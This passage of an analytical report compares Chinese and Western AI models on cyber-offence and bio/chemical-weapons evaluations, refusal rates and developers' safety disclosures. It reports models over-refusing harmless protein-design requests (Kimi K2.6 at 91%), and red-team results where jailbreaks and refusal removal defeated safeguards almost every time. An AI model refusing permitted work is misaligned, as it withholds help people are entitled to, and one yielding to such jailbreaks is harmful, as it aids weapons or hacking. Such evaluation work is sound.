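The Chinese and American models are almost indistinguishable in knowledge. All 18 models beat the human experts on WMDP biology, including a Qwen model small enough to run on a good home computer. The expert score is easy to beat, though, because it comes from two specialists who answered without looking anything up.

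The ranking depends heavily on the question format. DeepSeek-R1 came first on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test. On BioLP-Bench, which requires finding the mistake without a list of options, it scored less than half as much as o4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker with a failed experiment has no such list, so BioLP-Bench is probably the better guide to how much a model could help.

The clearest gap between Chinese and American models is in refusals. DeepSeek-V3 refused about one in eight of the SOSBench biology requests, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused nearly all. But Mistral's model refused only 18%, so low refusal rates were not limited to Chinese models. Several American models also had low refusal rates on a separate list of 454 harmful chemistry questions. DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3% of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.2%, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 21.8%. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's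 smallest models, had the highest refusal rate, at 92.7%.

### How the scores became zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory converted each result into a "safety score", where higher means safer, and set a yellow line (its early-warning level) for that score. For cyber, the safety score is the share of the benchmark that the model fails. A model crosses the line if it solves more than 40% of CyBench or scores more than 50 on PACEbench. None of the 18 models came close to the CyBench line, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within nine points of the PACEbench line.

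The laboratory reported in its abstract that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. In the cyber section, however, it wrote that it could not rule out that frontier models had crossed the line, and it recommended extra safeguards for any near it. It also considered existing benchmarks too unrealistic to test for the red line, and wanted security experts to make that judgement. The cyber section's more cautious conclusion is the better summary, because the tests made little effort to draw out each model's full ability.

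For biology, the laboratory set one line for troubleshooting and another for knowledge. The troubleshooting score is the average of a model's error rates on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, so a lower score means a more capable model. The laboratory set the line at 41.3%, the average for human experts, who get 61.6% of BioLP-Bench and 21% of ProtocolQA wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scores about 51% and o4-mini about 45%, so both are still on the safe side, but the laboratory thought that more skilful prompting might already push the best models across the line.

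The knowledge score averages four numbers: the model's error rates on WMDP biology and on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic, and its refusal rates on two lists of harmful requests. For DeepSeek-V3 that is

(15.6 + 33.3 + 54.9 + 12.8) ÷ 4 ≈ 29,

far below the line of 55. By the same sum, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B stay above the line. A similar calculation for chemistry, with a line of 51.3, leaves only Llama 3.1 8B above it, with o4-mini just short.

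Nearly every model crossed two of the laboratory's three biological and chemical lines, but the laboratory concluded only that it was "unable to rule out" that most models were in the yellow zone. This caution was reasonable, because it regarded the lines as preliminary and thought that better ones would need detailed threat modelling. Still, a developer that applied the published numbers literally would have had to put almost every model under stronger safeguards.

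The knowledge score also has a serious design flaw, because it averages knowledge with refusals, which the framework treats separately. Llama 3.1 8B scores 64 mainly because it refuses so much. If a user removed the refusals from this open-weight model, its score would fall to about 20.

### The harder cyber tests of February 2026

Version 1.5 of the report, by Liu and colleagues, covers models available by the end of January 2026 and includes a much broader range of Chinese developers than before. The cyber tests included models from Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba, but none from DeepSeek.

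The expanded version of PACEbench has 32 scenarios: 17 with a single vulnerable machine, seven with several machines, five with attack chains and three with up-to-date firewalls of the kind real websites use. The scoring weights also changed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the ten models on this test, with 0.335 out of 1, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 0.280. The best Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-max (0.190), ByteDance's Doubao (0.170) and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 (0.166), scored well below those two but slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro (0.161). Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 0.063.

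No model completed an attack chain. Some broke into the first machine but couldn't use it to reach the next one. Liu and colleagues concluded that the threat of advanced autonomous attacks remained low. They didn't sort the models into zones for cyber, as the laboratory had done seven months earlier, so it is unclear whether they thought any model needed stronger safeguards.

Some details in both reports are unreliable. The 2026 text says no model got past a firewall, but the results table shows the equivalent of one success in three for MiniMax-M2.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The text also names a ByteDance model as the worst performer, although xAI's Grok-4 scores far lower in the table. The 2025 text gives DeepSeek-V3 a CyBench score of 25%, but in the table that score is DeepSeek-R1's. These errors don't change the overall findings, but the firewall error matters because the ability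 to get past a target's defenses is exactly what a cyber threshold should detect.

One countermeasure sets two AI agents against each other. A "red" agent attacks a piece of software and reports each flaw it exploits, and a "blue" agent uses the report to repair the code. After five rounds, the blue agent had fixed 90% of the test cases without breaking the software. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated, up to 60% of cases ended with the service down.

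This could be very useful to a company securing its own website, but it doesn't make the model less helpful to an attacker. The paper did not test the safeguards a developer would apply to a model that crosses a cyber threshold, such as blocking malicious requests or checking customers' identities.

### No new results on biology and chemistry

Liu and colleagues updated five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. They still list biological and chemical risks in their overall scheme but report no new tests of them. They give no reason for this in the introduction or the change log.

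The laboratory may have dropped biology and chemistry because the old tests were no longer informative. It had already found in 2025 that nearly all models scored too high on benchmarks of hazardous biological knowledge for the tests to separate them. It may also have considered detailed results on weapons too sensitive to publish. Neither reason would justify dropping the subject without comment, because the laboratory had been much less able to rule out danger in biology and chemistry than in cyber.

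The two reports contain biological and chemical scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, but none for models from Zhipu, Moonshot or MiniMax.

### ForesightSafety Bench

Another Chinese team did publish new biological and chemical results. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on risks ranging from privacy to self-replication. The team is based mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It includes Yi Zeng, who called risk thresholds a core element of frontier safety at the time of the Seoul summit.

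The team put harmful scientific requests, some their own and some from SOSBench, to 13 of the models. They asked directly and then with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained restricted content. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced restricted content, so lower is safer.

| Model | Biology, direct | Biology, jailbreak | Chemistry, direct | Chemistry, jailbreak |
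|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-max | 34.3 | 6.4 | 22.2 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28.2 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.2 | 24.3 | 9.1 | 19.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 19.3 | 39.2 | 8.9 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2 | 53.6 | 9.8 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 56.8 | 8.9 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 14.2 | 60.6 | 10.8 | 51.3 |

The models' resistance to jailbreaks didn't consistently depend on their country of origin. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did much better than Kimi K2, and Qwen3-max did far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, did worst.

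Tong and colleagues take the Speciale result as evidence that maximizing a model's reasoning makes it less safe. But DeepSeek may equally have put less effort into safety training for that version, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-max and Kimi K2.5 all produced restricted content more often when the testers asked directly than when they tried a jailbreak. The testers suggest that ordinary scientific questions can act as accidental jailbreaks, and call for more research. The judging model may also have classified some harmless textbook answers as dangerous.

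Several models appear in both the Shanghai and Beijing tests, and the results for two of them are hard to reconcile. In Shanghai, Llama 3.3 70B refused 59% of the SOSBench biology requests, while Qwen2.5-72B refused only 33%. In Beijing, where some of the questions came from SOSBench, both models produced restricted biological content at the same rate, in 15.2% of direct attempts. The Shanghai researchers counted refusals and the Beijing team counted harmful answers, and a vague reply is neither.

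The Beijing benchmark also touches on nuclear and radiological hazards, which the Shanghai framework leaves out, but it groups them with mechanics and optics under physics, so they have no separate score. Hacking is similarly grouped with financial crime and terrorism under "illegal and malicious use". Most models produced almost nothing harmful in that category when asked directly. With jailbreaks, the rate of harmful responses was 47.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 33.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.4% for GLM-4.7. These rates measure how often a model writes harmful responses, not whether it could break into a computer system.

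### Concordia AI's monitoring and CAICT's benchmark

Concordia AI's monitoring platform follows many models over time, so it is better at showing trends. Its first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, combines each model's capability and safety scores into a risk index. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of that report, the highest index rose over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology and 17% for chemistry.

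The GPT and Claude families had a low risk index throughout. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier in all three areas and then safer, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. Refusal rates were generally low. Only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the SOSBench biology requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

The best CyBench score rose from 25% to 40% in the year that Concordia AI examined. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line is at 40%, so the leading model had reached it within a few months of the July report, assuming that the two organisations ran the benchmark in similar ways. Liu and colleagues did not resolve this in February 2026, because they summarised the old CyBench results and gave scores only for the new PACEbench.

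CAICT also runs a safety benchmark, but it is weaker evidence on weapons and cyber misuse because companies that take part to impress customers have little reason to publicise bad results on pathogens or hacking.

### How the methods compare with Western practice

Shanghai AI Laboratory relied heavily on automated tests, which are cheap and easy to repeat on 18 models. British government testers at UK AISI go further in both fields. Their *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting in an actual laboratory, and finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on all three. For cyber, UK AISI grades tasks by the human skill they require, from a technical non-expert to an expert. A result like "can do the work of an apprentice" is much easier to connect to a threat than a score of 25% on CyBench.

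Shanghai AI Laboratory does not describe any expert red-teaming for biology or chemistry, in which specialists question a model freely and follow up on whatever it gets right. A biologist can notice an error that would ruin the experiment, or a detail that no textbook would give.

The laboratory acknowledges that the most direct measure would be a human uplift study, in which some volunteers work with the model and others without it. It ran none for biology or chemistry, although it was able to run large studies with people and had recruited 8,913 participants to test whether models could change their opinions. A study of weapons-related skills is harder because it needs safe substitute tasks and careful security, but the laboratory might have learned more from a few dozen volunteers than from another thousand multiple-choice questions.

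The laboratory also tested the models as released. A determined attacker would first remove an open model's refusals, so Western testers try to draw out a model's full ability. The laboratory could have removed the refusals from most of the open models and retested them, because it ran them on its own machines. It described its biological and chemical tests as "low-elicitation" and warned that they might underestimate the danger.

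Western companies' own tests are often inconclusive too. The main difference is that the best Western testers combine several methods, so they can use one to correct another.

### What a score says about help to an attacker

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. In the July 2025 tests, each CyBench run was limited to 30 messages. An AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition that year, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The two results come from different contests, but a criminal group could give a model more time and better tools than the laboratory did.

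High scores can also be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B, the small Alibaba model, got 73.5% on WMDP biology, well above the human experts, but only 19.4% on ProtocolQA, about what it would get by guessing among five options. It can recognise facts about dangerous biology but can't help someone whose experiment has failed. The published version of WMDP also leaves out the most sensitive material, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model knows the most dangerous details.

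Studies with people support this caution. Shanghai AI Laboratory cites earlier research in which GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly, while the models tested with volunteers gave them no significant advantage over an internet search. Newer models might do better. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report still found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk from biological and chemical weapons, given the practical barriers to making them.

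Refusal scores measure unmodified models. The large gap in refusals between DeepSeek and Claude understates the practical difference, because users can remove refusals from DeepSeek's open models but not from Claude.

The laboratory's 2025 tests also excluded some of the most worrying combinations, those of models with specialised biological software, because it had no standard benchmark for them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several such tools throughout a project, from planning an experiment to automating the laboratory work.

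All of these results are old by the standards of the field. The laboratory warned in 2025 that its thresholds might be obsolete within months. In February 2026, the models in its tests could not get beyond the first machine in a chain. By July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed about half of the long simulated attack in the British and American test. The scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 are therefore weak evidence about the models Z.ai and Moonshot now offer for download.

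## What outside testers found in Chinese models

Testers outside China have examined newer and stronger Chinese models than the Chinese institutions did. They found that the best ones were several months behind the leading American models at hacking. Most Chinese models refuse dangerous requests less reliably than the leading closed models, but so do most Western open-weight models in the same tests.

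### Hacking ability

UK AISI based its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

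UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it later gave to Kimi K3. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and stalled at around step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which was more than seven months behind on long attacks.

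UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such tests. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The testers made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so they probably underestimated those abilities slightly.

The Chinese models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but if the model keeps stalling at the same step, repetition achieves little.

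CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with the British result on short tasks and puts the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. It also compares GLM-5.2 with the stronger American models that had come out since:

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | – | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
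| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI switched off the American companies' outer filters for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what the public could get from them.

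Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and scored higher on ExploitBench. In the joint British and American test, it scored 32.2%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. This GLM-5.2 score is three points higher than the one in CAISI's own report, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable. Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

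On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given a way in. The simulation has no active defenders and was designed with a route to the target, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

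The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep rated GLM-5.2 more highly than the governments did. They found that it matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Both results could be right, because discovering a flaw is a different task from turning a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 did badly on ExploitBench, which tests only the second task.

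### Why estimates of the lag differ

V4-Pro is about two months behind the American frontier in overall ability, according to DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

CAISI's method treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. It assumes that the probability of model *i* solving task *j* is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly 13 times the odds. If V4-Pro solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93%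 of them.

The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different tests. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. CAISI's figure is therefore more reliable for general ability. It is less informative about hacking, which only one of the nine tests covered, so it doesn't contradict UK AISI's estimate of a shorter lag, five months, on short cyber tasks.

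### Biology and chemistry

Outside testers have published much less about what Chinese models can do in biology and chemistry. CAISI's biological test of GLM-5.2 measures whether the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A detailed wrong answer would therefore count as dangerous, even if following it would ruin an attacker's experiment.

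The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the developer of the model Beam, gives the newest figures on chemistry. They cover the chemistry questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Shanghai AI Laboratory also used. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5%, Kimi K3 77% and Beam 62.4%.

Beam's developer stands to gain if its rivals' models score high. It rates Beam's biological risk as limited because it believes the model adds nothing significant to what existing open-weight models already offer. A developer can thus use Chinese releases to excuse the risks of its own model, which is the cumulative problem that Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge in their open-weight companion.

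General science tests suggest that Chinese models trail American ones by less in biology than in hacking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as high as either American model. Neither test measures practical help with a weapon. Still, Chinese models are not necessarily several months behind in biology just because they are in cyber.

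### How often the models refuse

In the most quoted American evaluation, from September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%. The figures don't show how often R1-0528 would have answered the same requests without the jailbreak.

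When the research group FAR.AI asked DeepSeek V4-Pro directly for help with all four CBRN hazards, cyberattacks and other terrorist activities, the model refused every time. When the group tried to defeat the safeguards, it succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in every field. The group's report, *Security Stress Test*, adds that the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding afterwards. DeepSeek had evidently trained V4-Pro to recognise these requests, but the training would do little to stop people who kept trying after the first refusal.

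GLM-5.2 resisted malicious prompts better. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either, and V4-Pro's occasional refusals barely slowed UK AISI's tests.

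These cyber refusals depend on the purpose the user gives. That is partly unavoidable, because a company testing its own defences needs the same attack code as a criminal.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

### Refusals in biology, model by model

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct comparison of Chinese and Western models on biology in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Each asked for practical help making something already dangerous more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. They put every request to 19 models five times, for 75 answers per model.

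| Group | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Chinese | Kimi K2.6 100%, GLM-5 73%, MiniMax M2.7 72%, Qwen3 Next 48%, DeepSeek R1 15%, DeepSeek V3.2 1% |
| Western, open-weight | NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 89%, Llama 3.3 70B 1%, Mistral Large 3 1% |
| Western, closed | four Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 100%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 45%, GPT-5.4 Mini 11%, Amazon Nova Pro 9% |

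The simple averages are 52% for the Chinese models, 31% for the Western open-weight models and 76% for the Western closed ones. These averages are fragile because there are only three Western open-weight models, one of them from 2024. The spread within each group is more informative, since all three groups range from near zero to around 90% or more.

Weidener and colleagues conclude that a provider's jurisdiction does not predict refusal. Their formal test (p = 0.393) compared how ten American and six Asian models responded to harmless requests, because refusing those can't be a response to real danger. The test is a reasonable way to look for national differences in general caution, but it doesn't establish that the two groups are equally good at refusing harmful requests.

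Kimi K2.6's perfect score is less impressive because the model also refused harmless protein-design requests. It refused 91% of them, according to the live results table from Applied Scientific Intelligence, where Weidener and colleagues work. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless requests and GPT-5.5 refused 58%, so Moonshot's model isn't the only overcautious one. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 9 percentage points for Kimi K2.6, 23 for Opus 4.7 and 42 for GPT-5.5.

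The Kimi result is also hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was more cautious in biology than other Chinese models, a group that seems to have included Kimi K2.6. The most likely explanation is that the two groups of testers accessed the models differently. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, while Weidener and colleagues used online services, where a host can block requests before they reach the model. Weidener and colleagues also counted empty and blocked answers as refusals. If a host's filter produced Kimi's score, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that filter.

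SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran a larger test with 398 dangerous requests and 144 harmless ones, written by specialists with PhDs. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the 52 models tested refused anywhere from under 10% to almost 100% of the dangerous requests, and that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. The accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), found that at least one of the 52 models would answer the vast majority of the dangerous questions. A user who gets a refusal from Claude can therefore try a more permissive model, whatever country it comes from.

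### Effort, open weights or the choice of models

Some of the reported gap comes from the choice of models. A comparison of DeepSeek with Claude sets an open model against one of the most cautious closed ones. Two closed American models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Amazon Nova Pro, refused fewer harmful biology requests than DeepSeek R1.

The models also don't divide by country on broader tests of harmful behaviour. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores from Stanford University in which Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 0.79 out of 1, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick 0.71, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air 0.55, DeepSeek R1 0.48 and xAI's Grok-4 0.40. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the institute lists Llama 4 at 0.66, R1 at 0.47 and Grok-4 at 0.40. These tests cover many harms besides weapons and hacking, so they are better evidence of a company's general attention to safety than of its policy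 on pathogens.

Open weights explain another part of the gap, because the strongest refusals often come from filters that run separately from the model, and downloaded weights don't include them. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety-policy code, which suggests they came from a filter. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30% within three months when Google added blocking to its online service, and the model was no less helpful on harmless questions.

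In its refusal tests, CAISI ran the American models with their public filters on and the Chinese models without any filters, as they would run if users hosted them. Testing without filters is the right way to assess the danger of a published model, but it is a poor test of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's efforts to prevent misuse on their own websites. CAISI acknowledges that the companies' own services might have given different results.

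But open-weight models can have high refusal rates. NVIDIA's Nemotron refused 89% of the harmful biology requests and GLM-5 refused 73%, while Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek V3.2 refused about 1%. These companies all faced the same limits on filtering, so the differences probably reflect how much they trained their models to refuse. The 2025 DeepSeek result supports the same conclusion. If CAISI's 8% is a simple average of all four American models, the open-weight gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the malicious requests, about a third of R1-0528's rate.

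It is therefore fair to criticize DeepSeek for weak effort on its 2025 models, and equally fair to criticize Meta for Llama 3.3 and Mistral for Mistral Large 3. The criticism is much less fair to Chinese developers in general. Even good refusal training gives limited protection, though, because refusals can be removed. CAISI tested no model with its refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

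In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on catalogued software flaws, while OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss solved 42.2%. On CyBench, another hacking test, gpt-oss did better, solving 49.5% to Kimi's 40.0%. If CAISI's set-up was similar enough to Shanghai AI Laboratory's, gpt-oss had crossed the laboratory's yellow line of 40% on CyBench, while Kimi had only reached it.

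By June 2026 the open-weight model most capable at hacking was China's GLM-5.2, according to both UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, overtook it in July. A Chinese developer's decision to publish weights now matters more than a Western developer's, because it can give attackers capabilities that no other freely available model has.

### The testers' interests

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When the department published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates". Under that leadership, CAISI has an incentive to find Chinese models weak and unsafe.

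Politics may have affected which results came out, and when. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results were delayed for months because the department's leaders were indecisive. In August 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna complained to the department that it was no longer publishing CAISI's results on how Chinese models manipulate their output. The rest of Khanna (2026) relies on the published Kimi K3 findings.

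The measurements look more trustworthy than the press statements. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing the scores that Z.ai and DeepSeek had reported on standard tests. It also published findings that don't help the American case, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks. Its estimate of that model's hacking ability agrees with the British estimate.

Weidener and colleagues work for a company that wants models to help with legitimate biology, so they have a reason to emphasise unnecessary refusals. They sensibly keep their 15 harmful requests private for safety, so outsiders can't judge whether all of them deserved a refusal.

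Chinese developers have said little in response. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission, which they called "illegal distillation". Axios asked Z.ai for comment and got no reply.

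## What companies disclosed and how they were rated

### The July 2025 disclosures

In July 2025, seven months after the AIIA Commitments launched with 17 signers, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying them out. The count of 18 comes from CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the ministry think tank that manages the alliance. By January 2026 the number of signers had grown to 22. CAICT doesn't name the 18 companies or the five newcomers, but at least one of the 18 must have joined after the launch.

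The disclosures contain 43 examples of company practice under the pledge's six commitments, covering safety teams, risk management, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. That averages fewer than three examples per company across all six commitments, but CAICT calls them "typical" practices, so it may have counted only a selection.

CAICT's summary doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks. Individual companies may have covered them, but that seems unlikely given the rest of the report. When CAICT advises developers to set red lines, it cites Alibaba, which checks its products for problems with personal data, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If one of the 18 companies had disclosed a threshold for biological weapons or hacking, CAICT could have cited a Chinese example.

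The cyber work that CAICT credits to Chinese companies is defensive. Tencent built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI components for known flaws, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and runs simulated break-ins. These efforts protect the companies' own systems, as the pledge requires, but don't measure how much a model would help an attacker.

A company that reports thorough safety testing may have tested for something other than weapons or cyber misuse. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that ten of the 17 original signers contributed to national AI safety standards that took effect in November 2025. One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to a standard, tests whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

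CAICT probably hadn't verified the companies' disclosures, since it suggests that future testing could confirm them. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which all signed the pledge, also helped with CAICT's report. American pledges have a similar weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, argue that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

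### The disputed second round

In October 2025, AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments, the revised pledge that CAICT and others launched in July. A reader commenting under the article called this highly misleading. The reader said the document was the alliance's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

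CnAISDA's revised text is a pledge in form. The association's members promise to follow it as a code of conduct, and its seven commitments are continuing duties, not scheduled tasks. But the members are research institutions, and the launch announcement names no company that signed. CAICT said it would next work with signing companies on disclosures and tests. Its January 2026 report gives the number of signers for the original pledge but not for the revision.

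DeepSeek's absence is poor evidence that it had lost interest in safety. There is no public list of the companies that joined, and no sign that DeepSeek refused an invitation from CAICT. The claim that DeepSeek took part in the July disclosures is plausible, but CAICT's count of 18 companies doesn't confirm it because the companies are unnamed.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul Commitments are a clearer test, because each signer promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. None of the three Chinese signers, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, appears to have done so. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of them had fulfilled the commitments. In December 2025, METR found that twelve companies had published such policies, none of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists no framework for Z.ai.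 The index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so the evidence on them is older.

However, a November 2025 Future of Life Institute sheet on the Seoul Commitments appeared to list Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress, but the institute's comparison of frameworks that month included none from Z.ai. The listing may be based only on Z.ai's answers to an institute survey. Either way, Z.ai hasn't fulfilled a promise to publish a framework if outsiders can't find it. The nearest equivalent is the open-weight companion, which Z.ai co-wrote as advice to developers in general.

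IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute also missed the deadline and still had no framework in December 2025. By then, 12 of the 17 non-Chinese Seoul signers had published one, according to METR's list, compared with none of the three Chinese signers. Three companies are too few to establish a national pattern, but Z.ai has less of an excuse than IBM or Samsung because its models are much closer to the frontier.

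### What developers publish about dangerous abilities

Developers describe a new model's abilities, limits and test results in a model card, also called a system card. A company that had tested whether its model could help with weapons would normally report the test there or in a technical paper. The Future of Life Institute compared what nine developers had disclosed about their flagship models.

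| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Could not confidently rule out the lower weapons threshold, so stronger safeguards apply | Detailed results, but no formal threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | High, below Critical |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert level | Above the alert level, below the critical level |
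| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after them | Moderate |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Test scores without a risk level | Test scores without a risk level |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details of any evaluation | One hacking score, reported as a measure of performance |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

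Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The score is relevant to misuse, but Z.ai presented it as a selling point and didn't say what score would be too dangerous. Anthropic, by contrast, reported Opus 4.7's result on the same benchmark as part of its assessment of cyber risk.

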